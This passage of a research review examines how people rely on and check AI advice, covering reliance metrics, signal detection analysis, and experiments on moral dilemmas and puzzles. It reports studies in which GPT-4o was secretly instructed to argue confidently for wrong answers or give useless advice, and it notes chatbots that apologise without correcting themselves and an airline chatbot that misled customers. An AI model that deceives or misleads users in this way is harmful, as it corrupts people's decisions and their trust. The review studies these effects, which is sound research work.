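When the AI is right more than half the time, $2p-1$ is positive, and people become more accurate just by following it more often. Schoeffer and colleagues consider only such systems, but by the same arithmetic, people become less accurate by following more often when the AI is right less than half the time. Whether more reliance looks good therefore depends on the AI's error rate in the task, which the researcher often chooses. A design feature that made people follow all advice more readily would seem helpful in a task with few AI errors and harmful in one with many.

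The AI's error rate can also affect figures for overreliance. The formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis divides the number of right answers that people gave up by the number of all disagreements. By that formula, Group A's overreliance is 20% (12 out of 60) in the first task and 40% (24 out of 60) in the second, although the group behaves the same way in both. Dividing instead by the number of times the AI was wrong gives 60% in both tasks.

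### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a set of methods that psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell cases apart from the general readiness to say yes. Applied to advice, it assumes that each verdict strikes the user as more or less believable, and that she follows it if it passes some threshold. Right verdicts may on average strike her as more believable than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

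$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of right advice that people follow, and $F$ is the share of wrong advice they follow. The function $z$ turns each share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how far apart right and wrong advice seem to the user, and is zero if she can't tell them apart. The criterion $c$ is the position of her threshold for following advice, which is positive if she is reluctant to follow it and negative if she follows it readily.

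In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, made by lay people or doctors on subjects from skin lesions to faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. The table compares these rates with those of the invented groups and the hotel-review experiment. The values of $d'$ and $c$ for the real experiments are approximate because they come from rates averaged over many people.

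| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (invented) | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Group B (invented) | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, prediction only | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, with highlighted words | 39% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Berger and colleagues | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

In both real experiments, people were reluctant to give up their own answers and only slightly better than chance at choosing when to do so. Even this small ability may not come from examining the advice, since a participant could switch in the right cases just by remembering that her first answer was a guess.

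Berger and colleagues also tried a procedure in which one person answers without seeing the AI's answer and, if the two disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. Their $d'$ was about 0.48, barely above the 0.43 of people who received advice, yet the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall. Berger and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ordinary advice both to poor discrimination and to people following the advice too little. Judging by these averages, following too little seems to have mattered more in these tasks, where the AI was right 77% of the time.

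*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best threshold depends on how good or bad each outcome is, so a high threshold isn't a fault in itself. If a missed melanoma is much worse than a wasted appointment, the woman should set a high threshold for accepting "harmless". She would then see a dermatologist more often about both harmless and dangerous moles, without necessarily getting better at telling them apart.

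Researchers can claim that a change to the AI's output improves discrimination only if they show that it affects responses to right and wrong advice differently. Schemmer and colleagues tested their two ratios separately. Highlighting raised the RAIR from 30% to 39%, which was just significant, and the RSR fell from 72% to 69%, which was not significant. They concluded that participants hadn't simply followed the AI more often. But a significant change in one ratio and a non-significant change in the other don't establish that the two changes differ. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a direct test of that difference in another experiment. Explanations made people follow advice slightly more, but the increase did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the paper does not treat the resulting gain as better discrimination.

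### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both the person's answer and the AI's, judges correctly how likely each is to be right, and picks the better one. By this standard, relying on advice that turns out to be wrong can still be appropriate. If an app is right about 90 moles in 100 and nothing about a particular mole suggests an error, accepting the app's verdict that it is harmless is a good decision even if the mole is a melanoma.

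The comparison uses four scores, which Group A can illustrate in the first version of the task. The numbers count right answers in the 60 disagreements, and they assume that a perfect reader could spot every AI error from what is on the screen:

- The baseline is the best score from always following the same side. Always following the AI gives 40.
- The benchmark is the best score from choosing case by case, which is 60.
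- The restricted benchmark is the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as Group A did, which was 36 times. She would use all 36 on cases where the AI was right, miss the 4 others, and be right to keep her own answer in the remaining 20, for a score of 56.
- Group A's actual score is 32.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark, 20 answers, is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sides. Guo and colleagues express the losses as shares of it:

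$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{60-56}{20} = 0.2 \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{56-32}{20} = 1.2$$

Group A lost little by following the AI slightly too seldom and a lot by following it in the wrong cases. For Group B, the same calculation gives a reliance loss of 0.4 and a discrimination loss of 0.8. Group B's discrimination loss is smaller even though it is no better than Group A at telling right advice from wrong, because people who follow nearly all the advice have fewer chances to choose the wrong cases. Discrimination loss therefore measures how many right answers people lost by choosing badly, given how often they followed the AI. Unlike $d'$, it doesn't measure how well they can tell right advice from wrong.

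Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from an American law-school entrance test. Participants had followed the AI more often than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this overreliance was why explanations hadn't helped. The reanalysis found that following the AI too often reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which lowering everyone's trust would have done little to fix.

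Another reanalysis looked at an experiment by Lai and Tan on hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that, in nearly every condition, they would have done better by always following it. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also using the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

The benchmark depends on what the ideal decision-maker could have known, which is hard to decide. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people could learn, from random errors, which don't. If all of an AI's errors are random, even the ideal decision-maker can't find them, and the benchmark falls to the baseline. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower estimate of the benchmark. Their main results use the upper estimate, which assumes that every outcome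 in the data can be predicted from the details of the case, and they report that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

### Why trust ratings and behaviour diverge

Many of these experiments also include a questionnaire. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight asked participants how confident they were in their decisions, five used a scale for trust in automation, and four asked about perceived trust in another way. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements from 1 to 7 after the last review, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." The average was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown that people accepted correct advice more often with highlighting. Even when the two measures are correlated, the link can be modest. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026),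 people's stated readiness to rely on the AI correlated with following its advice at 0.43.

One reason is that participants answer the questionnaire about the system as a whole but make decisions about one review at a time. Someone may think well of the AI in general and still be sure that it is wrong about a particular review.

People also follow or ignore advice for reasons unrelated to trust. Schoeffer and colleagues list time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence among them. The woman who used the mole app, for example, did so because of a four-month waiting list.

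The statements can be a poor fit for the AI being rated. One of Schemmer's was about whether the AI would keep the participant's best interests in mind, which suits a financial adviser better than a program that sorts hotel reviews. Some researchers also call reliance a "behavioural trust measure", so when a paper reports that trust went up, readers need to check whether it measured ratings or decisions.

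Trust ratings may help predict whether someone will open the app again, which we can't learn from any single decision. But we can't judge whether a rating of 6 out of 7 is too high or too low until we know how accurate the system is.

### Recording the checks themselves

A final answer shows what a person decided, but not whether they checked the AI's advice. To find that out, researchers can record how long people take after seeing the advice and whether they open its sources, ask for evidence, or decline to answer.

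Each of these records is ambiguous. A long pause may mean that someone is checking, confused or interrupted. Extra time spent on an explained verdict may only be time spent reading the explanation. A click shows that someone opened a source, but not that she read or understood it. An unexplained verdict often gives users nothing to click, and if they look elsewhere, they may use another browser window that the researcher can't see. In chatbot conversations, researchers can label the messages in which users check or challenge an answer, but the labels also miss whatever people do outside the chat.

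What people consult may matter as much as how long they take. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the AI's explanations more said they were more ready to rely on the AI, while those who used the underlying evidence more said they were less ready. This is only a correlation, and people may go to the evidence because they are already sceptical.

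A lay user who can't judge a verdict may reasonably decline to answer, but a forced choice between "genuine" and "fake" doesn't allow this. An "I don't know" option lets researchers count such responses separately from guesses.

Raees and Papangelis found that experimenters often add features meant to make people think harder but barely measure how people engage with them. A good process measure, such as whether people open the sources, would have to predict how well they tell right advice from wrong. If people who open the sources reject more wrong advice but no more right advice, the clicks probably indicate useful checking. If they reject more of both, they may have been warier from the start.

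Nearly all the measures in this section also assume that each question has one right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that questions put to generative AI often have no single right answer, and that users can do more with the output than accept or reject it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a letter to her landlord may keep two paragraphs, rewrite one and delete the rest. It is hard to calculate a weight of advice or a RAIR when someone uses the output in this way.

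### Checking that the experiment prompts

Participants who have to give a first answer have already done some scrutiny, because working out the problem themselves is one way to test the AI's answer. The mole app never asks for the user's own opinion. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions with AI involve no independent human judgement beforehand, and that people may hold on to a first answer because they have given it. Asking for a first answer may therefore partly explain why participants in the hotel-review experiment were reluctant to switch.

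Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation along with the question, while others made their own prediction before seeing it. Accuracy and error rates did not clearly differ between the two versions. But Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the best achievable scores did differ, so similar accuracy may hide differences in how well people used the advice.

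Other features of an experiment can also make people more attentive. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) required participants to select the features that the AI had highlighted before giving a final answer. This ensured that they read the explanation, so the experiment could not show whether they would have read it unprompted.

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed participants advice only when it contradicted their first answer, because none of ten students in a pilot had changed an answer that the AI agreed with. This saved time, but participants knew about it, so they could take any advice as a sign that they might be wrong. In ordinary use, an AI's answer often confirms what the user already thinks. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. If so, people may check least in the cases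 of agreement that RAIR and RSR leave out.

Just asking "Is this correct?" has a similar effect. Kubsch warns that asking people to evaluate a claim makes them check it. This applies to almost every experiment described here, since participants know that their task is to judge the AI's answers.

Researchers can avoid some of this prompting by using a concurrent design and comparing people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none. This shows how many extra errors the advice causes in the group as a whole, but not which individuals it persuaded. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model that infers how people use advice without asking them for a first answer, then tested its predictions in experiments. Researchers could also give people a task that merely uses the AI's answer, such as writing to a friend about the mole, and record whether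 they look anything up before they start.

The prompts in a typical experiment probably make lay users check more than they would at home, but low motivation may make them check less. Raees and Papangelis warn that the online workers in most of these experiments may put in little effort. Someone who stands to gain 12 cents by judging a hotel review correctly has much less reason to check an AI's answer than someone asking about a mole on her arm.

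## What people do with AI verdicts that come without reasons

Few experiments have compared the effect of an AI's verdict given without reasons with that of the same verdict given with reasons. Most of the AI advice in this literature comes with at least a sentence or two of justification, so people who follow it may have found the justification convincing. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using a language model's advice on moral dilemmas. These dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the results show how much advice changes people's judgements but not whether it improves them.

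### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The advice in their first two studies always included reasons. In the first, 189 people in the UK read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice arguing for either the selfish or the generous option. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Participants then used a slider, scored from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous), to mark what should be done.

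Participants who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice. Whether the advice was attributed to a philosopher or an AI made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 on a 100-point scale).

The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. Its 490 participants gave their opinion on a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions, and then saw AdviceAI's advice on the dilemma and answered again. AdviceAI was GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave half the participants useful answers to their questions and the other half answers that only looked useful. The useless version advised one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy three kinds of potted plant. Participants noticed the difference, rating the useful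 version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50.

Both groups received the same sensible passage of advice on the dilemma. The paper's model coefficients imply that selfish advice moved answers about 17.6 points in the selfish direction, whichever version participants had used. Generous advice moved them less, by about 6 points after the useful version and 11 after the useless one. Given the margin of error, the bad record could have reduced the advice's overall effect by about a fifth, but not by much more.

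Only the third study included advice without reasons. All 663 participants used the helpful version of AdviceAI and then received advice to choose the selfish option. One group got the reasoned passage from the earlier studies. Another got a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the text equally long. The last group got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated when sold too cheaply.

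The bare recommendation moved answers 6.9 points towards the selfish option, while the absurd reasons moved them the same distance away from it. The difference between these two groups accounts for about 9% of the variation in how far people moved (a partial eta-squared of 0.09). Landes and colleagues did not predict this reversal in their preregistered plans and advise caution about it.

Advice with good reasons did not have a significantly different effect from advice with none. The average across the two groups moved from 25.3 to 16.9, a shift of 8.4. The bare recommendation produced a shift of 6.9, so the recommendation with good reasons must have produced one of about 10. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 4 points on this 3-point difference, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of the advice. The safer conclusion is that a recommendation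 has a substantial effect without any reasons, and that this study was too small to show whether good reasons add a little more.

Landes and colleagues mention a similar result by Krügel and colleagues, who used a single life-or-death dilemma and also found that adding a short justification to ChatGPT's recommendation did not make it more persuasive.

### A check for obvious faults

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it "seems good enough". On this account, people check the content only for signs that something is badly wrong, which is a much weaker check than weighing an argument. The effect of the absurd reasons fits Mercier's view that bad reasons count against a claim, but the other result fits less well with his view that good reasons change people's minds.

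However, the participants rated the good reasons as better than none and were more likely to say that those reasons had made them rethink. They largely rejected the idea that the recommendation itself was a reason to change their answer, but the group that received only a recommendation also changed its answers.

The result could also mean that people defer less than Landes and colleagues think. The dilemma already mentions the main reason for selling the laptop online, which is the extra $100. A blunt recommendation may have led participants to give that reason more weight, in which case they were reconsidering the question for themselves. A better test would use a question people can't easily reason through themselves, such as whether a mole is harmless. The reversal is also open to interpretation, since some participants may have taken the talk of sentient laptops as a joke mocking the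 selfish option.

If people do check mainly for obvious faults, they are more likely to accept an unexplained verdict than a badly explained one. The sentient laptop was an obvious fault, but the mole app's one-word verdict, "harmless", contains nothing that could reveal a mistake.

### Puzzles with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people on questions with right answers. The AI always gave a short rationale, so the results are not about unexplained verdicts. They are still relevant because participants could have found the AI's errors by working through the problems themselves.

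Participants answered seven puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could open a chat window with GPT-4o beside each puzzle, ask it anything and then type any answer. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to about half the puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

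In the first study, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without AI. The others opened the AI chat on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they gave the AI's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

The second study, with 485 people, gave some participants 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest unlimited time. In the third, with 450 people, some received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others received no bonuses or feedback. The table shows how often people followed the AI after opening the chat, and their sensitivity $d'$, which would be zero if they followed right and wrong answers equally often. The $d'$ values are approximate because they are calculated from average rates.

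| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

"Followed" is used loosely here, because Shaw and Nave did not ask people for a first answer, and the AI's wrong answers were the mistakes that people tend to make anyway. Someone who thought of 10 cents, opened the chat and read "10 cents" counts as having followed the AI. The $d'$ values therefore partly measure how good people were at the puzzles, and they are not comparable with those from experiments that counted only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

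Comparing accuracy with and without the AI avoids this problem. In the first study, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. But people opened the chat on only half the puzzles. If an unopened chat had no effect, the drop on the puzzles where they opened it was probably about 27 points.

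The time limit made people worse at the puzzles. On one puzzle that everyone had to solve without AI, 46.9% succeeded with no time limit and 32.6% with a 30-second limit. The limit did not make people consult the AI more, and its effect on how selectively they followed the AI was not statistically reliable. Shaw and Nave say AI can "buffer" time pressure, meaning that people who used it at least twice still solved 71.3% of the puzzles under the limit when it was right. The same people solved 12.1% when it was wrong.

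The bonus and feedback had a larger effect. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, up from 20.0%. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become warier of the AI. The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which could reveal that the AI was often wrong.

The same incentives also raised success on the puzzle people solved alone, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Relative to these baselines, wrong answers from the AI lowered success by about 12 percentage points without the incentives and 19 with them. The baselines are noisy because each person solved only one puzzle alone, so the drop may not really have grown, but there is no sign that it shrank.

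### Who rejected the wrong answers, and how sure people felt

Shaw and Nave pooled their data, including a small online repeat of the first study, to see who was misled. When people had opened the chat and received a wrong answer, they gave that answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still failed 7.1% of the time. People who scored higher on a two-minute test of reasoning ability, or who said they enjoy thinking hard, were more likely to reject wrong answers and solve the puzzle, while people who said they trust AI were less likely to do so.

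Reasoning ability probably helped because these puzzles reward it. A clever person who knows nothing about dermatology has no similar way of catching the mole app's mistakes. The trust ratings are harder to interpret because participants gave them after the puzzles and may have based them partly on how helpful the AI had just seemed.

Shaw and Nave call the first of the three outcomes "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But that outcome includes both someone who copied the answer without reading and someone who spent two minutes working through the AI's rationale and was taken in by it. The difference matters because persuasive explanations can mislead people who do read them.

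Access to the AI also made people more confident. In the first study, people with AI rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Those who had received more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident. In the third study, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Still, a confidence rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being correct.

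### Advisers of undisclosed quality

In the moral-advice experiments, an adviser swayed participants even though they had just seen it talk nonsense. An experiment on lie detection suggests that people do take an adviser's accuracy into account when told what it is. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants earned money for picking out the real one. They first guessed alone on five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could keep their own or switch.

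The AI was GPT-4, which had identified the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Bhattacharya and colleagues chose transcripts so that each adviser was right once, twice or three times out of five. They varied what participants knew about the source by telling some of them how accurate their adviser was. The paper's introduction describes the advice as guesses and mentions no reasons.

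With the best adviser, people detected the truth more often than alone, whether or not they knew its accuracy. With the worst one, they did significantly worse than alone if they didn't know how inaccurate it was. When they did know, they relied on it less and the loss disappeared. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked people how accurate they expected the AI to be, and attribute the excessive reliance to people expecting too much of the weaker advisers.

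Those expectations had some basis, however, because GPT-4 was better than chance at this task. The worst adviser was right only 20% of the time because the researchers had selected transcripts that GPT-4 got wrong.

The contrast with AdviceAI may come from the kind of information people had. A stated accuracy of 20% is easy to apply to the next guess, while some silly answers about potted plants are weaker evidence of whether a sensible passage on selling a laptop is sound. The lie-detection participants also had money at stake and a right answer to find.

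People can also decline to consult an AI. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, who offered participants a lie-detection algorithm that was right 67% of the time, without telling them its accuracy. Only a minority used it, but those who did nearly always followed it. Similarly, Shaw and Nave found that people left the chat closed on almost half the puzzles but mostly went along with it once they had opened it. Some scrutiny may happen before the AI answers, when people decide whether to ask it a question.

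### What users do unprompted

Participants in all these experiments knew that researchers were studying their judgements. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead studied ordinary chatbot conversations. These came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers see their conversations with ChatGPT. Biswas and Lin paired each chatbot answer with the user's next message and had a language model label the 489,283 pairs.

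A pair counted as "qualifying" if the chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that someone could check and the user's reply engaged with it. There were 368,644 of these, and each received one of three labels. Suppose that a chatbot tells a user her mole is harmless:

- If she asks what makes it say so, or whether it is sure, she is *checking*.
- If she replies that the mole looks more like a melanoma, she is *challenging*.
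- If she goes on to ask which sunscreen to buy, she is *accepting*, whether or not she has said that she agrees.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the qualifying pairs. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

The model's labels have had only a limited test. One person, who could not see the model's other information about each case, reviewed 200 replies labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels. If all the cases the reviewer rejected were acceptance, the rate of scrutiny would fall to about 26%. Nobody reviewed the replies labelled as accepting, so it is unclear how many checks the model missed. No second person labelled the same cases, so it is also unclear whether people can apply these categories consistently.

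The records also leave out everything that happens outside the chat. If a user checks the answer on a medical website and comes back satisfied, her next message looks like acceptance. If the website contradicts the chatbot, she may come back with an objection, which counts as challenging, or she may never come back. Conversations that end with the chatbot's answer produce no pair, so the data exclude both the user who reads "harmless" and does nothing more and the user who reads it and rings a doctor.

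The 28.7% figure is therefore the share of replies in which a user visibly questioned the answer, among users who kept talking, not the share of AI answers that people check. People who share conversations publicly may also pick unusual ones, such as those in which they caught the chatbot making a mistake.

The average also hides large differences between conversations. Among conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, the tenth with the most questioning had a questioning rate above 70%. These highly questioning conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. Users can see that something is wrong when code fails to run, but faults in a piece of writing are seldom so visible, and an error in a verdict about a mole may never become apparent.

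Biswas and Lin did not record whether each answer gave reasons, so their data can't show whether people question unexplained verdicts more. They did detect appeals to research, experts or another authority in about 32% of the answers in qualifying pairs, although a small audit suggests that about a third of these detections were mistaken. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address. Users may have seen links that the records don't include, but in the saved text, chatbots referred to evidence far more often than they gave users a way to inspect it.

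When a chatbot gives an answer without reasons, the easiest way to check it is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. This is a form of scrutiny, but it relies on the same source the user is trying to check. Alnasser and colleagues found that, when challenged, chatbots often apologise without changing their answer, so the user may not learn much from the reply.

### Chatbots that speak for an organisation

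Many people encounter AI through an airline, a clinic or an employer, and may take its answers as the organisation's own. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to such cases. They found few studies of these systems in real use, so most of their evidence comes from related tasks such as AI-assisted search and quizzes. The studies include answers both with and without explanations.

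Their most useful contribution is to separate three ways a user may respond to a wrong answer. She may be sceptical of it, recognising that it might be wrong. She may try to verify it against another source, whether or not she finds the error. And she may or may not rely on it. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. Researchers have mostly inferred scepticism and verification from reliance, as Shaw and Nave did when they counted every adopted wrong answer as surrender.

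People can doubt an AI's answer and still accept it. In one of the reviewed studies, Liu and colleagues planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers and recorded what 77 people did with them. Those who relied on the chatbot most tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task properly, and they sometimes accepted the misinformation even after hesitating over it.

General warnings do little to produce such action. Kıyak and colleagues found that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues lowered people's trust in AI as a source, but AI-generated misinformation still influenced them just as much. Such warnings apply equally to every answer, so they give users no reason to doubt any particular one. More specific information looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found that people caught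 more errors after reading descriptions of where a system tended to fail.

Organisations can't rely on users to catch their chatbots' errors, and may be legally responsible when users miss them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. It is reasonable for customers to trust what an airline's chatbot tells them about the airline's own rules.

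### Is it a mistake to follow the AI?

The same defence applies more widely. Following a system that is usually right can be a good policy even though it sometimes means following an error, as with a mole app that is right nine times out of ten. When an experimenter plants errors in half the answers, this sensible habit looks like a failure of judgement. Shaw and Nave partly accept this, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy where a system is statistically superior to the user.

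Their own data support the objection more strongly than that remark suggests. In the first study, where the AI was wrong about half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people without it. If $q$ is the share of puzzles on which the AI is right, and people treat it as they did in that study, the share that they solve is

$$0.710\,q + 0.315\,(1-q)$$

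This exceeds the 45.8% that people solved alone whenever $q$ is above about 0.36. The table gives the same calculation for the third study.

| | Solved alone | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong | AI accuracy above which access helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

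If the AI had been right 90% of the time, people who behaved as they did in the first study would have solved about 67% of the puzzles, but they would have solved 90% by copying every answer. Their mistake would then have been consulting the AI too seldom, rather than giving in to it too readily, as the word "surrender" implies.

One reply to the objection is that a person can generally follow a reliable system and still reject the errors she can spot. In these puzzles she can spot them quickly, since a 10-cent ball and a bat that costs a dollar more add up to $1.20. Yet most people who received wrong answers didn't reject them. The group with bonuses and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers while following right answers slightly more often, which shows that people could have found more of the errors than they usually did.

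This reply shows that people missed errors they could have caught, but not that they were unreasonable to miss them. Participants without a bonus had little to gain from checking, and those who expected ChatGPT to be good at puzzles had little reason to think checking was necessary. People checked more effectively once errors cost them money and feedback exposed those errors, as we would also expect of someone who makes an effort when it is worthwhile.

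The confidence ratings support a second reply. Someone who knowingly takes a claim on trust should remember that it might be wrong. In the first study, though, people with AI were on average 77% confident but solved about 51% of the puzzles, a gap of 26 points. People without AI were also overconfident, by about 20 points. If we read the ratings as estimates of the percentage correct, better answers justified about half of the extra confidence that came with the AI.

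But this too depends on what people could have known. A confidence of 77% would be modest for someone who believed that the AI was right nine times out of ten. People were equally sure of right and wrong answers, which shows that they hadn't noticed the errors, but not that they had deferred carelessly. A careful person who saw no sign of an error would also be equally sure in both cases. People who can't judge an answer could also say that they don't know, but an experiment on stakes found that they say this far less often when an AI is available.

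The moral-advice experiments are harder to reconcile with the objection. Sensible deference ought to depend on the adviser's record, yet AdviceAI swayed people just as much after they had seen it give nonsensical answers. They may have been responding to the good reasons in its final advice, which would be reasonable whoever gave them. The third study casts some doubt on this, because a recommendation without reasons also swayed people, but it came from the version of AdviceAI that had been helpful. None of these studies gave people an unexplained recommendation from an adviser they had seen fail, which would be the best test of whether their deference was sensible or careless.

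Moral advice also raises concerns beyond accuracy. Landes and colleagues point to philosophers who think that something is wrong with believing that meat-eating is immoral just because a friend or a priest says so, even if the belief is true. A person who defers in this way doesn't come to understand why the act is wrong, and may be no better at judging the next case. Few people would object in the same way to a patient who accepts a diagnosis that a mole is harmless without understanding dermatology.

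For factual verdicts, then, the objection is right that the 80% rate at which people followed wrong answers doesn't measure their irrationality, but only if the system is usually right and the user has some reason to think so. In the lie-detection experiment, people expected a capable AI because AI is often capable, and the worst adviser misled them until someone told them its accuracy. The woman with the mole app is in the same position if she judges it by what she has heard about AI in general. Her expectation may be reasonable, but it isn't evidence about this particular app.

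## How the stakes of a decision change scrutiny

We would expect people to check an AI's answer about a mole on their skin more carefully than one about a hotel review. Researchers have looked for this difference, but they have defined "stakes" in very different ways, and several measured what people say about AI rather than what they do with its answers.

### What can be at stake

Stakes are what the user or someone else gains or loses by the decision being right or wrong. The mole app can illustrate the main kinds:

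- The participant can lose money, as when a researcher pays a woman for each mole she classifies correctly and fines her for each mistake.
- She can come to harm herself, because the mole is on her own arm.
- Somebody else can come to harm, because the mole is on her daughter's arm.
- The researcher can merely describe the subject as serious. She reads a story about a patient with a mole and says how far the patient should trust the app.

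A participant's answer about a patient in a story has no consequences for anyone. Researchers still mostly use money or stories to create stakes, because it would be unethical to leave a participant's melanoma untreated to see how carefully she checks an AI's output.

Serious decisions also tend to differ from trivial ones in difficulty, time pressure and accountability, and a simple calculation helps to keep these apart from stakes. Let $q$ be how likely the user thinks it is that the AI is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ what she would save by finding it, and $c$ what the check costs her in time and effort. Checking is worth her while if

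$$q\,d\,L > c$$

Higher stakes raise $L$. A harder question lowers $d$, because a lay user is less likely to spot a mistake. Time pressure raises $c$. Accountability, or having to justify the decision to someone, adds the risk of embarrassment to $L$, but it may also lead the user to choose whatever is easiest to defend, such as doing what the app said.

By the same calculation, higher stakes should make no difference if she is sure the app is right or sure she couldn't detect a mistake. In either case, the left side stays near zero however much she has to lose.

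### Why vigilance should rise with the stakes

Long before chatbots, psychologists expected people to check information more when more was at stake. In *The Achilles’ heel of the truth bias?*, Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2024) agree with Levine that people believe by default, and reject Gilbert's claim that belief is automatic. They argue that because checking takes effort, people do it only when circumstances call for it, and that high personal stakes should be one such circumstance.

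They tested the idea without any AI. In their first experiment, 72 volunteers in Belgium listened to reports of two robberies. Each report had a male and a female speaker, and participants knew in advance which speaker would say only false things. The false statements made one robber look worse and the other better, while the true statements described crimes of similar gravity. Participants then proposed a prison sentence for each robber and rated, for example, how dangerous he was. Anyone who disregarded the false statements should have judged the two men about equally.

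Everyone received 5 euros for taking part, and one group was told it could earn another 5 for each robber sentenced fairly. People who weren't offered this bonus judged the robber whom the lies made look worse 0.74 points more severely than the other, on scales that ran to 7 or 10. The gap disappeared among those who were offered it (−0.02).

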